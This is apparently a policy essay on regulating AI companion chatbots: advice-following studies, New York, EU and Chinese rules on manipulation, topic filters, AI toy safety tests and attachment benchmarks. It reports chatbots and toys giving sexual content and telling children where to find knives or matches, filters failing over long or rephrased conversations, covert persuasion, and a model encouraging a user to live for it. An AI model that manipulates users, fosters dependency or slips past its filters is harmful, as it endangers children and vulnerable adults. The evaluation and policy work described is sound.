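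A decision such as selling a house is harder to reverse than an opinion about basic income. The best evidence on whether people act on a chatbot's advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed such problems reported following its advice. The share was still above 60% when the advice concerned consequential or irreversible steps.

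These figures are self-reported, and they overstate the chatbot's influence, since 59.5% of a control group who had talked only about hobbies also reported following advice. Even so, the trial suggests that high stakes alone do not make people ignore a chatbot. Giving the model personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, another small effect.

### Whether vulnerable people are swayed more

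A 2018 experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues suggests that robots sway children more easily than adults. Participants judged which of several lines matched another in length, a task that is easy to do alone. They sometimes answered after three small humanoid robots had all given the same wrong answer. Children aged seven to nine scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults went along with a group of people but not with the robots.

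Other studies made this contrast between children and adults less clear. Nicole Salomons and colleagues, also in 2018, had adults play a game with no obviously right answer and found that they often changed their choices to match a group of robots. *Adults still can't resist*, a 2022 paper by Xin Qin and colleagues, also found that a social robot could induce conformity in adults. The widow's question about whether to sell is more like the game than the line test, because nobody can see the right answer just by looking. The 2018 line test measured pressure from a unanimous group, so its results may not apply to a child at home with one talking toy.

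There is less research on older people, and it is inconsistent. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 Japanese students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. The participants then read aloud a ChatGPT argument against each decision. In the diversion dilemma, 39% of the older group and 23% of the students reversed their judgement. In the footbridge dilemma, 41% of the older group and 32% of the students did.

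Across both dilemmas, the difference in reversals between the age groups fell just short of statistical significance. In the footbridge case, older people who changed their minds had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests. No participant had a history of dementia, so the study provides little evidence about people who do. It also cannot separate the effects of age from those of unfamiliarity with language models, because 84% of the students had used one before and only 12% of the older group had.

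In contrast, *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that when an AI system gave misleading explanations for wrong answers, trust in it dropped most among users aged 65 and over, though there were few of them. Both results can be true because people can sometimes spot a wrong explanation, but a moral dilemma has no answer to check. Trust may also be a poor guide to influence. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, general trust in AI did not predict who changed their minds, but finding the decision difficult did, in both dilemmas. By that measure, the widow is at risk because she is unsure what to do, and a 40-year-old in the same position might be too.

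The most important question for a design limit is whether a relationship with the companion adds to its influence. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships every day for five days. They came to feel closer to the model and more ready to take its advice, whether or not it remembered earlier sessions. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the model for advice than asking a friend or an expert. The study does not show that feeling closer made people more ready to take the advice, because they might simply have found it useful. In a separate task, people who had used the version with memory accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones.

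In Velez and colleagues' experiment, covert persuasion had a somewhat larger effect on participants who already trusted the assistant (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but chance could easily explain the gap. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of personal rather than political conversations raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points in 100. This doesn't show whether they would let AI decide where they live.

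Nobody seems to have tested whether people who are attached to a companion follow its advice on a decision as large as selling a home, and such a test would be hard to run ethically, so the risk has to be inferred. People act on chatbots' advice, become more willing to do so with use, and are easier to sway when they are uncertain. Isolated people also have fewer others to tell them that the advice is bad. These findings justify caution about large decisions, but not the assumption that every user is controlled by their companion. A sycophantic companion may do the most damage by agreeing with whatever the user already leans towards.

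### How New York, the European Union and China word the limit

The New York State Senate's text forbids outputs "framed as" the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals", whether or not the user asked for them. Like the rest of the law, this clause covers the widow only if she has skipped the age check. In that case, the companion could not reply "I think you should sell".

Under the clause, a companion could probably still say "Selling is the better choice", which is more assertive but not framed as anyone's opinion. It could also still supply the kind of claims that accounted for much of the persuasion in the political experiments. The clause does remove the appeal to the relationship, which matters in a companion because "I think" carries more weight when it comes from a trusted friend.

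The European Union's AI Act draws the line at manipulation and exploitation. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, when the European Commission also published non-binding guidelines on it. To show that a companion broke it, a regulator would have to establish four things:

- **A prohibited technique.** The system must use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. "I lie awake picturing you" is deceptive, since the companion does not sleep or worry. The guidelines also cover systems that learned to manipulate during training without anyone intending it.
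- **Distorted behaviour.** The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting what she does, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- **A different decision.** She must have decided something she would not otherwise have decided. This is hard to prove if she was already inclined to sell.
- **Significant harm.** The decision must cause significant harm to her or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. Selling her home far below its value should qualify, and buying the wrong kettle would not.

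Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. Again, the aim or effect must be to materially distort behaviour, and significant harm must be likely to result. Being 78 is not enough by itself; the companion would have to exploit something that came with her age, such as a failing memory. Her loneliness probably does not count either, because the guidelines treat it as something anyone may experience and leave its exploitation to Article 5(1)(a).

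Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that the law is generally written for vulnerabilities known in advance, whereas a companion can create them over time. The widow may have been quite independent when she bought her companion, then come to rely on its judgement after two years of evening conversations. Teo and colleagues also think the Act fits companions badly because nobody may have intended the harm. The words "or the effect" partly answer that objection, but a regulator would still have to reconstruct how hundreds of harmless-looking conversations led to one bad decision.

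Violations of Article 5 carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the guidelines, the article does not cover ordinary persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

China's rule has fewer elements. According to Latham & Watkins, it bans leading users into unreasonable and harmful decisions through "emotional manipulation or other means". "Other means" could include a one-sided selection of facts, which New York's clause does not cover. The harm does not have to be significant. But a regulator has to judge whether the decision was unreasonable, and sensible people disagree about decisions such as when to sell a house. The same article of the regulation forbids content that violates "socialist core values", so it limits operators' influence over users' decisions while preserving the state's influence over what users hear.

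| Reply to the widow | New York, if she has not proved her age | EU AI Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or reason | Allowed | Allowed, unless deceptive and likely to cause significant harm | Allowed, unless it induces an unreasonable and harmful decision |
| Opinion | Forbidden | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
| Nudge | Allowed, if it makes no emotional appeal | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
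| Manipulation | Forbidden if it appeals to emotion | Forbidden if significant harm is likely | Forbidden if it induces an unreasonable and harmful decision |

### When a neutral answer does harm

Suppose the widow wants to sell her home because she believes the neighbours are pumping gas through her walls. A companion that lists three estate agents and offers no view helps her act on a delusion. Arguing with her may not work either, and could end the conversation. The companion should instead try to influence her by acknowledging that she is frightened, without confirming the story, and suggesting that she call the gas emergency line and her doctor.

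The problem is more serious when a user plans self-harm, because the clause has no exception for emergencies. If a 15-year-old in New York tells a chatbot that he means to hurt himself tonight, "Please don't, I'm worried about you" is an emotional appeal, and "I think you should wake your mum" is an opinion. An operator can avoid both phrases by writing "Wake your mum now. A crisis counsellor can also talk to you straight away", which is just as urgent and makes no claim about the chatbot's feelings. But a cautious operator might give only a helpline number, so an explicit exception for danger to life would be safer.

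Health prompts are also a form of persuasion. The code of ethics for the companion robot ElliQ, which Berlinger and colleagues reprint, refers to the robot's "power to proactively promote and drive human behavior change". It acknowledges that users often trust and follow recommendations they never asked for. ElliQ negotiates wellness goals with its user and learns what she would rather not do. If she connects her doctors to the robot, they set some of the goals, such as medication instructions.

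Influence meant to help people does not always help them. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who discussed their problems with a chatbot were no better off in the long run than those who chatted about hobbies. A rule can reasonably allow more pressure behind a reminder to take a prescribed pill than behind general advice about how to live, because the reminder has a firmer basis.

### Opinions, topics or the user's own goals

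A ban on opinions is the easiest limit to check, since a tester can search transcripts for phrases like "I think" and "you should". It stops a companion from using a user's affection to win agreement with its opinions. But it also prevents the companion from answering directly when users ask what it thinks, and the operator can still influence them by choosing which facts the companion presents.

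Another approach is to ban certain topics, such as voting, wills and property. ElliQ already has a similar limit on what it can do, since it cannot see or manage financial data even if its user asks. Users would lose little from a ban on voting advice. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026. Property would be harder to ban as a topic, because the widow's question is also about her knee, her daughter and the garden her husband planted. A companion that refused to discuss the house could not help her with the subject that worries her most. If she has no one else to ask, the ban may leave her with less information when she decides.

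A third rule would allow influence only toward goals the user has set. This works well for health prompts. "You wanted to walk to the shop by spring" reminds a user of her own wish, whereas "people your age should walk more" imposes someone else's. The rule helps less when she is deciding whether to move house. If her goal is to stay independent, both a flat without stairs and the home she knows serve it, so the companion would still be choosing between them. A goal can also be dangerous, as when a girl with an eating disorder sets a target weight. And a companion that helps people formulate their goals can instill the ones it will later promote.

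Some safeguards would reduce that last risk. The operator could record each goal in the user's own words, with the date and the name of whoever suggested it, and ask her from time to time whether she still wants it. It should not let the companion propose goals that the operator would profit from. For someone with dementia, a carer might have to confirm the goals, but the carer might act out of self-interest, as relatives might when they control other settings.

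The three rules work best on different decisions. Goals the user has set are a good basis for everyday encouragement, and a topic ban suits voting, where good alternatives are easy to find. For large personal decisions that are hard to reverse, a companion could briefly give sourced facts and the main reasons on each side, without making a recommendation. It should then suggest someone independent to talk to, such as a solicitor or an advice charity, and not raise the subject again unless the user does. The operator should take no money from anyone who gains from the user's choice. Danger to life would override all of these limits.

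### The free-speech objection

Technology companies object that such rules suppress useful speech along with harmful speech. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, opposed New York's bill in a letter that June. It argued that the rules are so vague that companies cannot tell in advance which outputs would break them, and that companies will respond by withdrawing tutoring, creative writing and special education tools from young people. It also argued that a ban on encouraging users to isolate themselves could block public health warnings. CCIA wanted the bill to cover only children under 13, so that teenagers could keep using chatbots for research, and warned that strict rules could drive minors to foreign or underground apps.

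The letter does not invoke the First Amendment, but a constitutional challenge could build on the same points. American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and they recognise a right to receive ideas as well as to express them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to children. A court could view a ban on opinions less favourably than a ban on violent games, since the First Amendment protects political opinion most strongly. A 17-year-old who will vote next year might reasonably want to hear a chatbot defend a position.

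Defenders of the New York clause can reply that users may still hear every argument for and against a candidate from the chatbot, and that the clause applies equally to all points of view. It forbids only presenting a conclusion as the chatbot's own, which is arguably a false claim about the product because a chatbot has no personal convictions. A company could answer that it speaks through its chatbot, much as a newspaper speaks through an unsigned editorial. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself after using Character.AI, but that ruling does not bind other courts.

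The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss than the one about access to information, and legislators partly addressed it. In the final text, the phrase about simulating companionship, which CCIA singled out, covers only further features that the attorney general identifies in regulations, and narrow customer service systems are exempt. But "personal opinions" is still undefined, and the term might cover a homework chatbot telling a pupil that her second paragraph is stronger than her first. CCIA's proposed age limit would remove this uncertainty for teenagers by removing their protection altogether, although the attachment that gives a companion its influence is as much a problem for teenagers as for younger children.

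A ban on opinions would be much harder to defend for adults, because a competent widow is entitled to ask anyone or anything for advice. A ban on manipulation restricts far less of what she can hear. The attorney general could solve the problem of public health warnings more simply, by issuing a rule that telling a teenager with flu to stay at home does not count as encouraging isolation.

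## Confining conversation to a stated purpose

Purpose-bound communication means that a system keeps to a stated task and declines everything else. It is the strictest of the four limits because it removes most occasions for the other problems. A pill reminder that cannot discuss a widow's house cannot flatter her about it, remember her worries about it or persuade her to sell it. However, the limit also rules out the conversation she may have bought a companion for. Few companies would put it on a product they sell as a friend, so it mainly suits tools that people might come to treat as friends, and special modes for children.

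### Four ways to build the limit

The simplest method is a fixed script, in which people write every sentence in advance and the software plays them in a set order or picks among them. The operator can read everything the machine will say before anyone buys it. But the script doesn't adjust to the user's answers. If a user says she has already taken six tablets, the robot still offers to remind her again in ten minutes.

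A closed set of requests gives the user more freedom than a script. The software compares what she says with a list of perhaps thirty requests, such as "what do I take tonight?", and gives the prewritten reply for the best match. If nothing matches well, it says it did not understand. The wording is as predictable as a script's, but the software can choose the wrong match. It may mistake "I haven't taken it" for "I've taken it" and cancel the reminder.

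Many newer products use a general language model with an instruction such as "You are a homework helper. Politely decline other subjects." This is cheap to build and sounds natural, but the model can still produce text on any subject in its training data. The instruction's effect also tends to weaken as a conversation goes on. A 100-word instruction may be most of what the model processes at the start, but it is less than 2% after an hour of talk amounting to 6,000 words. If the model has already answered two questions about football, its own replies make a third answer more likely. Models playing a character in Liao and colleagues' tests also failed more often over longer conversations, though those tests measured harmful content, not straying from a task.

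The fourth method adds a second model as a filter. Trained on labelled examples, it estimates how likely a message is to be on topic and blocks any message that scores below a chosen threshold. It can check the user's message, the chatbot's draft reply or both. Users cannot easily change the filter's decisions by arguing with the chatbot, because the filter takes no part in the conversation. But a filter that checks one message at a time can miss a gradual change of subject. For example, it could pass "Where do people usually keep them?" because only the previous message mentioned knives.

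| Method | What the operator can promise | How it fails | Effect of a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | No sentence outside the script | Ignores what the user says | None |
| Closed set of requests | No sentence outside the list | Matches a request to the wrong reply | Little |
| Instructions to a general model | Nothing | Answers off-topic questions, especially from a persistent user | Usually makes failure more likely |
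| Separate filter | An error rate for the kinds of message it was tested on | Misses some off-topic messages and refuses some legitimate ones | Makes failure more likely if it checks messages singly |

Operators can combine the methods by having a language model interpret what the widow says, which it does far better than a list of phrases, and then choose a prewritten reply. The model might still choose the wrong reply, but it could not make up a dose.

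### What a good filter lets through

Suppose an 11-year-old boy sends a homework chatbot 200 messages a week, and 10% of them are unrelated to homework. The chatbot's filter misses 1% of the unrelated messages and wrongly refuses 3% of the homework messages. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Kind of message | Number a week | Filter's error | Errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off purpose | 20 | Lets through 1% | 0.2 |
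| On purpose | 180 | Refuses 3% | 5.4 |

The filter lets through one off-purpose message every five weeks, but it wrongly refuses the boy about once every school day. Of the 25.2 refusals he sees each week, 5.4, or roughly a fifth, are mistaken. He may decide that the filter is stupid and take his fractions work to a general chatbot without that limit.

An operator with 50,000 pupils like him would let through 10,000 off-purpose messages each week. Most will be about football or lunch, but a few will be about something more serious. A stricter threshold would let fewer through but increase wrong refusals, which are already 27 times as common as missed off-purpose messages.

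The calculation also assumes that every message has the same chance of getting through, but a curious child tries again. If he rephrases one forbidden question 50 times, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A filter that refuses one wording will probably refuse similar ones, which lowers the figure. But once he finds a wording that works, he can use it again and tell his friends. An operator needs many test messages to measure its miss rate, since failures this rare seldom appear in a short trial.

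### Toys that will talk about anything

The AI toys that consumer groups have tested instead hold open conversations with children and try to block unsuitable subjects. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that in 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, tested four toys for children aged 3 to 12. Some discussed sex in depth, offered advice on where to find matches or knives, and acted dismayed when the tester had to leave.

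The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy. According to Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model built for general use. The National (2025) reports that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in depth in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. A parent who tried the bear for two minutes in a shop would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

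Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarises PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys. Two of the toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as conversations continued. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The bunny, marketed for children as young as three, suggested looking for plastic bags under the sink and offered to help check.

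Alilo's bunny had also failed in 2025, and the company then announced a rigorous review. FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys that year, and in the 2026 tests its Kumma toy cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. A manufacturer can therefore fix a filter within a year, but parents cannot tell from an announcement whether it has done so.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined three other toys or toy versions, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. All three had safeguards on sensitive topics, yet the testers judged 27% of the outputs unsuitable for children. The testers deliberately asked about difficult subjects, so this rate may not hold in ordinary play. Among parents whose children used AI toys, 4% reported an inappropriate remark, but a third were unsure whether there had been one, so the true figure is probably higher.

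An operator that permits only listed subjects does not have to anticipate every harmful one, including less obvious ones such as plastic bags. A toy dinosaur limited to jokes, songs and facts about dinosaurs needs no special rule on knives. Common Sense Media found that many AI toys already handle simple requests adequately, such as for a joke or the sound a lion makes, when the voice recognition works. Parents might not miss broader conversation. In the organization's poll, 70% considered it extremely or very important that an AI toy help their child learn, while 22% wanted it to be a companion and 56% did not.

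On 24 November 2026, New York Governor Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on making, distributing and selling chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, according to *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026). It takes effect after 90 days, in late February 2027, so shops can still sell the toys at Christmas 2026. Violators face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and the attorney general need not prove that anyone was injured, according to the bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). By June 2026, legislators in California, Maryland and Pennsylvania had proposed similar moratoriums, though Maryland's had failed, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

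The moratorium applies to a toy that contains an "AI companion", a term borrowed from the state's earlier law on companion chatbots. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a New York employers' group, interprets the term as covering only systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by keeping data from earlier conversations, asking unsolicited questions about emotions and carrying on a personal dialogue. On that reading, the joke-telling dinosaur would stay legal. So might a toy that remembers nothing and never asks how a child feels, but will discuss any subject she raises, including where to find matches. Because the definition concerns relationships, it does not address the topics of conversation behind many of PIRG's most alarming findings.

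### Exemptions for narrow tools

S9051B, New York's law on chatbot features, exempts two kinds of narrow system from all twelve of its restrictions, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. One kind provides only customer service or information about a business's products. The other provides only "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". Both must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".

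"Unable" sets a strict standard. Software limited to a script or a closed set of requests meets it, because it has no other sentences to produce. A general model instructed to decline other subjects does not, because it can still discuss them and merely tends not to. A model behind the homework filter in the calculation would fall somewhere in between, since the filter lets through one message in a hundred and the law sets no acceptable error rate. A court might accept a filter that nearly always works, but an operator that relies on the exemption risks losing it over a single transcript that shows the filter failing.

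The exemption is also flawed because a system limited to a few topics can still be harmful. Suppose a 15-year-old tries to cancel her subscription through a customer service chatbot, and it replies that it has loved helping her and will be heartbroken if she goes. The chatbot has kept to its purpose, and if it cannot discuss anything else, S9051B does not forbid the appeal, though other consumer laws might. A better exemption would require narrow topics and also ban claims to have feelings.

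China's Measures exempt customer service, study and work tools as long as they do not involve ongoing emotional interaction, so coverage depends on the kind of relationship rather than the range of subjects. New York's rules cover a general assistant that answers questions on any subject in a businesslike way, but China's do not. A tutoring chatbot that sticks to physics but consoles a boy every evening about his marks could be covered in China, while in New York it might be exempt if tutoring counts as research assistance.

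China's test matches the harm better, but it is harder to apply in advance because a product's role can change with use. According to Just Security, a writing assistant can become a confidant and a study bot can become a friend, and the Measures offer no clear way to classify such products. Whether a boy's physics tutor counts as a tool may depend on how he uses it.

ByteDance's companion app, Maoxiang, limits its minor mode to characters who help with schoolwork. Only four remain when the mode is on, according to a Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper. An inspector can easily verify this by opening the app and counting the characters. The restriction removes the boyfriends and the emperors from history, but also storytelling that some children may have enjoyed.

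But a short list of characters does not by itself limit what they talk about. The physics teacher is presumably a language model instructed to act as one, so its reply to a child who mentions her parents' divorce depends on those instructions or on a filter behind them. A patient teacher who is available at midnight may also be easier to confide in than a fictional prince. The mode is also off by default. The app turns it on if a user says she is under age, but otherwise the user or a guardian has to, so the children who most want the other characters can avoid the mode by not saying they are under age.

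### Questions the user did not ask for

S9051B also sets a milder limit on scope for chatbots that may discuss anything. It forbids "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" and content about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user has written. The chatbot may still respond when a child brings up her feelings.

If a 13-year-old writes, "I got 4 out of 20 and I feel sick about it," a chatbot is allowed to reply that a mark like that is upsetting and offer to go through the questions. It must not ask ten minutes later, while they are working on a fraction, whether she is still upset. If she had written only "I got 4 out of 20", replying "You must be so disappointed" would probably break the rule, because she hadn't mentioned a feeling.

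The clause makes sense as a limit on attachment, because a question such as "How are you really feeling tonight?" invites the personal disclosure through which people form bonds with chatbots. The Business Council objects that the clause would stop mental health check-in tools from asking users how they feel. The objection is fair, because a check-in consists of little else. An operator could argue that a teenager who signs up for a daily check-in has solicited the question, but the clause also requires the question to be a direct response to a prompt, and signing up a month earlier hardly counts as one. The memo's other example, "How can I help you today?", is unconvincing because it does not ask about emotions.

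Children who do not volunteer their feelings lose most from the clause. If a boy's messages shrink over a month from paragraphs to single words, a human teacher has reason to ask if something is wrong, but the chatbot has to wait until he mentions it. This may be the right division of labour for a homework tool, provided that a teacher or parent also sees him.

### Whether tutoring tools would survive

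Business groups argue that S9051B will take useful tools away from pupils. In a memo, the Business Council objects that the bill has no exemption for education and that its definition covers homework helpers, reading aids and language-learning apps, which the Council says do not pose the risks of a companion. It adds that if operators withdraw these tools, children whose families cannot afford private tutors will suffer most.

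The memo criticized an earlier version of the bill, and legislators have since dropped two of the provisions it criticized, the pronoun ban and the right of individuals to sue. But the final text does not mention tutoring. The nearest exemption, for "research or technical assistance", might cover a tool that helps a sixth-former find sources, but probably does not cover one that teaches a seven-year-old to read.

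Defenders of the law can answer that a tutor does not need an exemption, because S9051B bans features rather than subjects. A chatbot can explain long division without claiming to be a friend, claiming to have feelings or flattering anyone. The memo gives the example of an AI tutor that could no longer say, "I think you did a great job on that answer." A tutor that said "Your method is right, but check the last subtraction" would comply and teach more.

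That answer is weaker on memory. A good tutor adapts to what a pupil found hard last week, but the law bars a chatbot from reusing "matters personal to the user" from an earlier session. A list of wrong algebra answers is probably not personal in that sense, but a pupil's remark that she panics in tests probably is, and it would help a tutor to know that. A school could enter such facts itself, as a parent could enter an allergy, but a child who studies alone at home has no school to do it. These are often the children the Business Council is worried about.

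The legislature could add an exemption for tutoring, but "homework" is a very broad purpose. *Romeo and Juliet* ends in two suicides, biology includes sex, and chemistry includes explosions. A filter that allowed all of this would allow nearly everything, and a child could open any subject by saying it was for school. An exemption for tools that teach a single subject would be narrower and would suit a physics tutor like Maoxiang's better than its homework helper. For general tutors, it seems wiser to keep the limits on friendship and flattery and to state clearly that a chatbot may remember a pupil's academic progress.

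### A robot that only listens

People may still bond with a robot that has a narrow range of language. PARO, the robot seal, has no language at all. *Say what you want, I'm not listening!* (González, Geiskkovitch and Young, 2023) describes a talking humanoid robot, 58 centimetres tall, that asked questions but made no attempt to understand the answers.

To start a session, the user touched the robot's head. It stretched, checked whether she had time to talk, and then asked one of 19 general questions, such as "What has been on your mind lately?" While she spoke, it turned its face toward hers and measured only the volume of the sound, to judge when she had finished. It then replied with one of 25 follow-ups, such as "Okay, tell me about it." After two of these, it asked if she wanted to continue. The only words it recognised were yes and no. It recorded nothing she said and had no internet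 connection. The researchers explained all this to the participants beforehand.

Fourteen people aged 66 to 88, all living alone in or near Winnipeg, Canada, kept the robot for about 48 hours. Half of them used it seven times or more, for an average of three and a half minutes a session. Nine said that talking through their thoughts this way had helped them. One participant, whose daughter called her antisocial, said she felt less lonely with the robot on. Another said it was "like having another person there", and a third called it "a lively entity", though aware of how little it did.

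This is weak evidence that the robot relieves loneliness. González and colleagues did not recruit lonely people or measure loneliness, and two days is too short for much of a bond to form. In questionnaires, participants reported less trust in robots' advice and more discomfort with robots after the study than before. Several saw the sessions as a way to think aloud, and one dismissed the robot as a talking doll. Still, at least one participant experienced the robot as company, even though it had fewer than fifty questions and follow-ups, and a robot that stayed for two years might mean more to her.

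A purpose limit can easily blur the difference between what a robot says and what users say to it. In the experiment, the researchers controlled everything the robot said, but users could say whatever they liked to it, and some found this freeing because nobody was recording them. Rules on scope usually restrict only what the machine says. They protect the user from bad advice and most kinds of persuasion, but not from coming to depend on having something to talk to.

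The robot's inability to understand what participants said creates a more serious problem. If a participant had told it that she wanted to die, it would have waited for silence and asked a general follow-up question. A fixed script prevents a machine from saying anything its designers consider harmful, but a line that seemed harmless when they wrote it can still be a terrible reply to what someone has just said.

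### When a child reports abuse

Suppose a ten-year-old girl using a maths tutor writes, "My uncle comes into my room at night and I don't like it." The topic filter correctly classifies this as not maths, and the tutor replies, "I can only help with maths. Shall we go back to question 4?" In the calculation above, this counts as a success, one of the 19.8 messages a week that the filter rightly refuses. But the girl may have been working up to that sentence for months, and she may take the reply to mean that she shouldn't mention such things.

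She might have told the tutor because it seemed safe. It cannot look shocked and has no connection to her uncle. One of the older participants in Winnipeg preferred a robot for a similar reason. She said it had no feelings or memories, so she could tell it anything. Similar disclosures will arise in elder care, such as when a woman tells her pill reminder that her son has taken her bank card.

A second check, trained to recognise signs of danger and placed ahead of the topic filter, would be safer than widening the tutor's purpose to include abuse. With a wider purpose, the language model might promise to keep the secret, or ask leading questions that later damage a police investigation. If a message triggers the check, the tutor stops the maths and gives a short reply written by child protection specialists. The reply should say that the child was right to tell someone, that it is not her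 fault and that the program cannot keep her safe itself, and it should offer to connect her to a children's helpline. The tutor should not simply tell her to ask her parents, who may be protecting the uncle, or automatically alert the adult who holds the account.

This check needs a different balance of errors from the topic filter. If it flags a word problem about an uncle who visits at night, a child reads an irrelevant message and returns to question 4. If it misses a real report of abuse, the tutor sends her back to question 4 without showing her the message. The operator should therefore accept many false alarms, but not so many that pupils learn to skip the message.

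New York's exemption discourages this design. Read literally, it does not cover a tutor that can respond to a report of abuse, because that topic is outside the tutor's purpose, and the text makes no exception for a child in danger. The state's earlier companion law requires a response to suicidal statements but not to reports of abuse, and it does not apply to a maths tutor. The attorney general can issue rules under S9051B and could declare that a fixed referral to help does not forfeit the exemption. Without such a rule, a careful operator would do better to give up the exemption and comply with the twelve restrictions, none of which stops a chatbot from giving a child a helpline number.

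## Testing whether a system keeps to its limits

An operator that accepts New York's twelve restrictions still has to find out whether its chatbot keeps to them. Some limits are easy to check because ordinary software enforces them. An inspector can confirm that memory is off by reading what the software sent to the model, and can check a one-hour session limit with a clock. Limits on what a chatbot says are harder to check because a language model can answer the same message in many ways.

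To test whether a chatbot keeps to a limit, a tester turns the limit into a question about each reply, such as "Does the chatbot claim to have a feeling?" The tester then sends messages likely to provoke a violation, and people or another language model grade the replies. The failure rate is the share of replies that violate the limit. It depends on the question, the messages and the grader, so two fair tests of the same chatbot can give very different rates.

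### Tests of a single reply

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a test from 53 Reddit posts by people who used AI as a companion. They sorted what these users described into 31 behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had three language models write 368 messages showing these behaviours. In one, the user calls the chatbot "the only one who truly understands me". Another model, Qwen-3, graded each reply to these messages as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four encourage companionship: excessive agreement, human-like claims, efforts to keep the user talking, and presenting the chatbot as better than people. The other four set boundaries, for example by referring the user to a friend or a professional.

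The four models tested, all from 2025, encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to refuse a human role when users wrote about love or friendship, but it and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries when users disclosed a vulnerability such as grief or loneliness. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries with those users. A company could therefore improve its score by choosing which kinds of message to include in the test.

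Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just when users are most vulnerable, but this result is partly due to their scoring. They count follow-up questions as a way of keeping the user talking, so "Oh no, that sounds really painful. Do you want to tell me what happened?" would probably lose marks, although it makes no false claim. Longer replies were also more likely to show any of the traits. The test therefore measures warmth and length as well as harmful behavior.

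INTIMA used one grader and one reply per message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes a later study that applied the same traits with three AI graders and took the majority grade. All three gave different grades in only 1.6% of judgments. This is limited evidence that the graders agreed, because it leaves out every case in which one grader disagreed with the other two. Even three graders choosing at random among three grades would all differ only 22% of the time.

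### Tests of a growing attachment

Testing a chatbot with a single message cannot show how it behaves once its user has become fond of it. Liao and colleagues used simulated users to press each model toward a particular harm. Of the failures in seven-reply conversations, 84% began after the first reply, and about 16% began only at the sixth or seventh. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, failed in 5.4% and 8.1% of these conversations, while the older Qwen3-32B failed in 57.9%.

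Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, tested attachment more directly. They had a language model play four adults, including Ray, a 58-year-old widower who starts with small talk. In some conversations, Ray grew attached to the chatbot. He thanked it for more than practical help, then said he felt a real connection, and finally treated it as one of the most important relationships in his life. In others, he treated it as a person, let it make his decisions, or combined all three behaviors. He continued even if the chatbot suggested that he talk to other people. Control conversations included none of these behaviors.

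Eight models went through 800 such conversations of up to twelve exchanges each. Two AI graders scored every reply on seven signs of encouragement, from 0 for setting a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the user. The main grader's average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model, with GPT-5 at 0.40 and Gemini 3 Flash at 0.82. Every model except the two Claude models encouraged users significantly more under all three kinds of pressure at once than in the control conversations. Large and small models from the same company scored similarly, which suggests a company's training choices matter more than a model's size.

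Twelve exchanges are still very few. In a trial run of 36 exchanges, a Grok model called the user "my beloved" and supported the user's choice to live entirely for the chatbot. None of the simulated users was a child.

### When the graders disagree

Singh and colleagues' two graders ranked the models in almost the same order, but they used the scale very differently.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 as grader | GPT-5.2 as grader |
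|---|---|---|
| Replies scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average score in control conversations | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Models that encouraged users significantly more under combined pressure | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Highest model average divided by lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |

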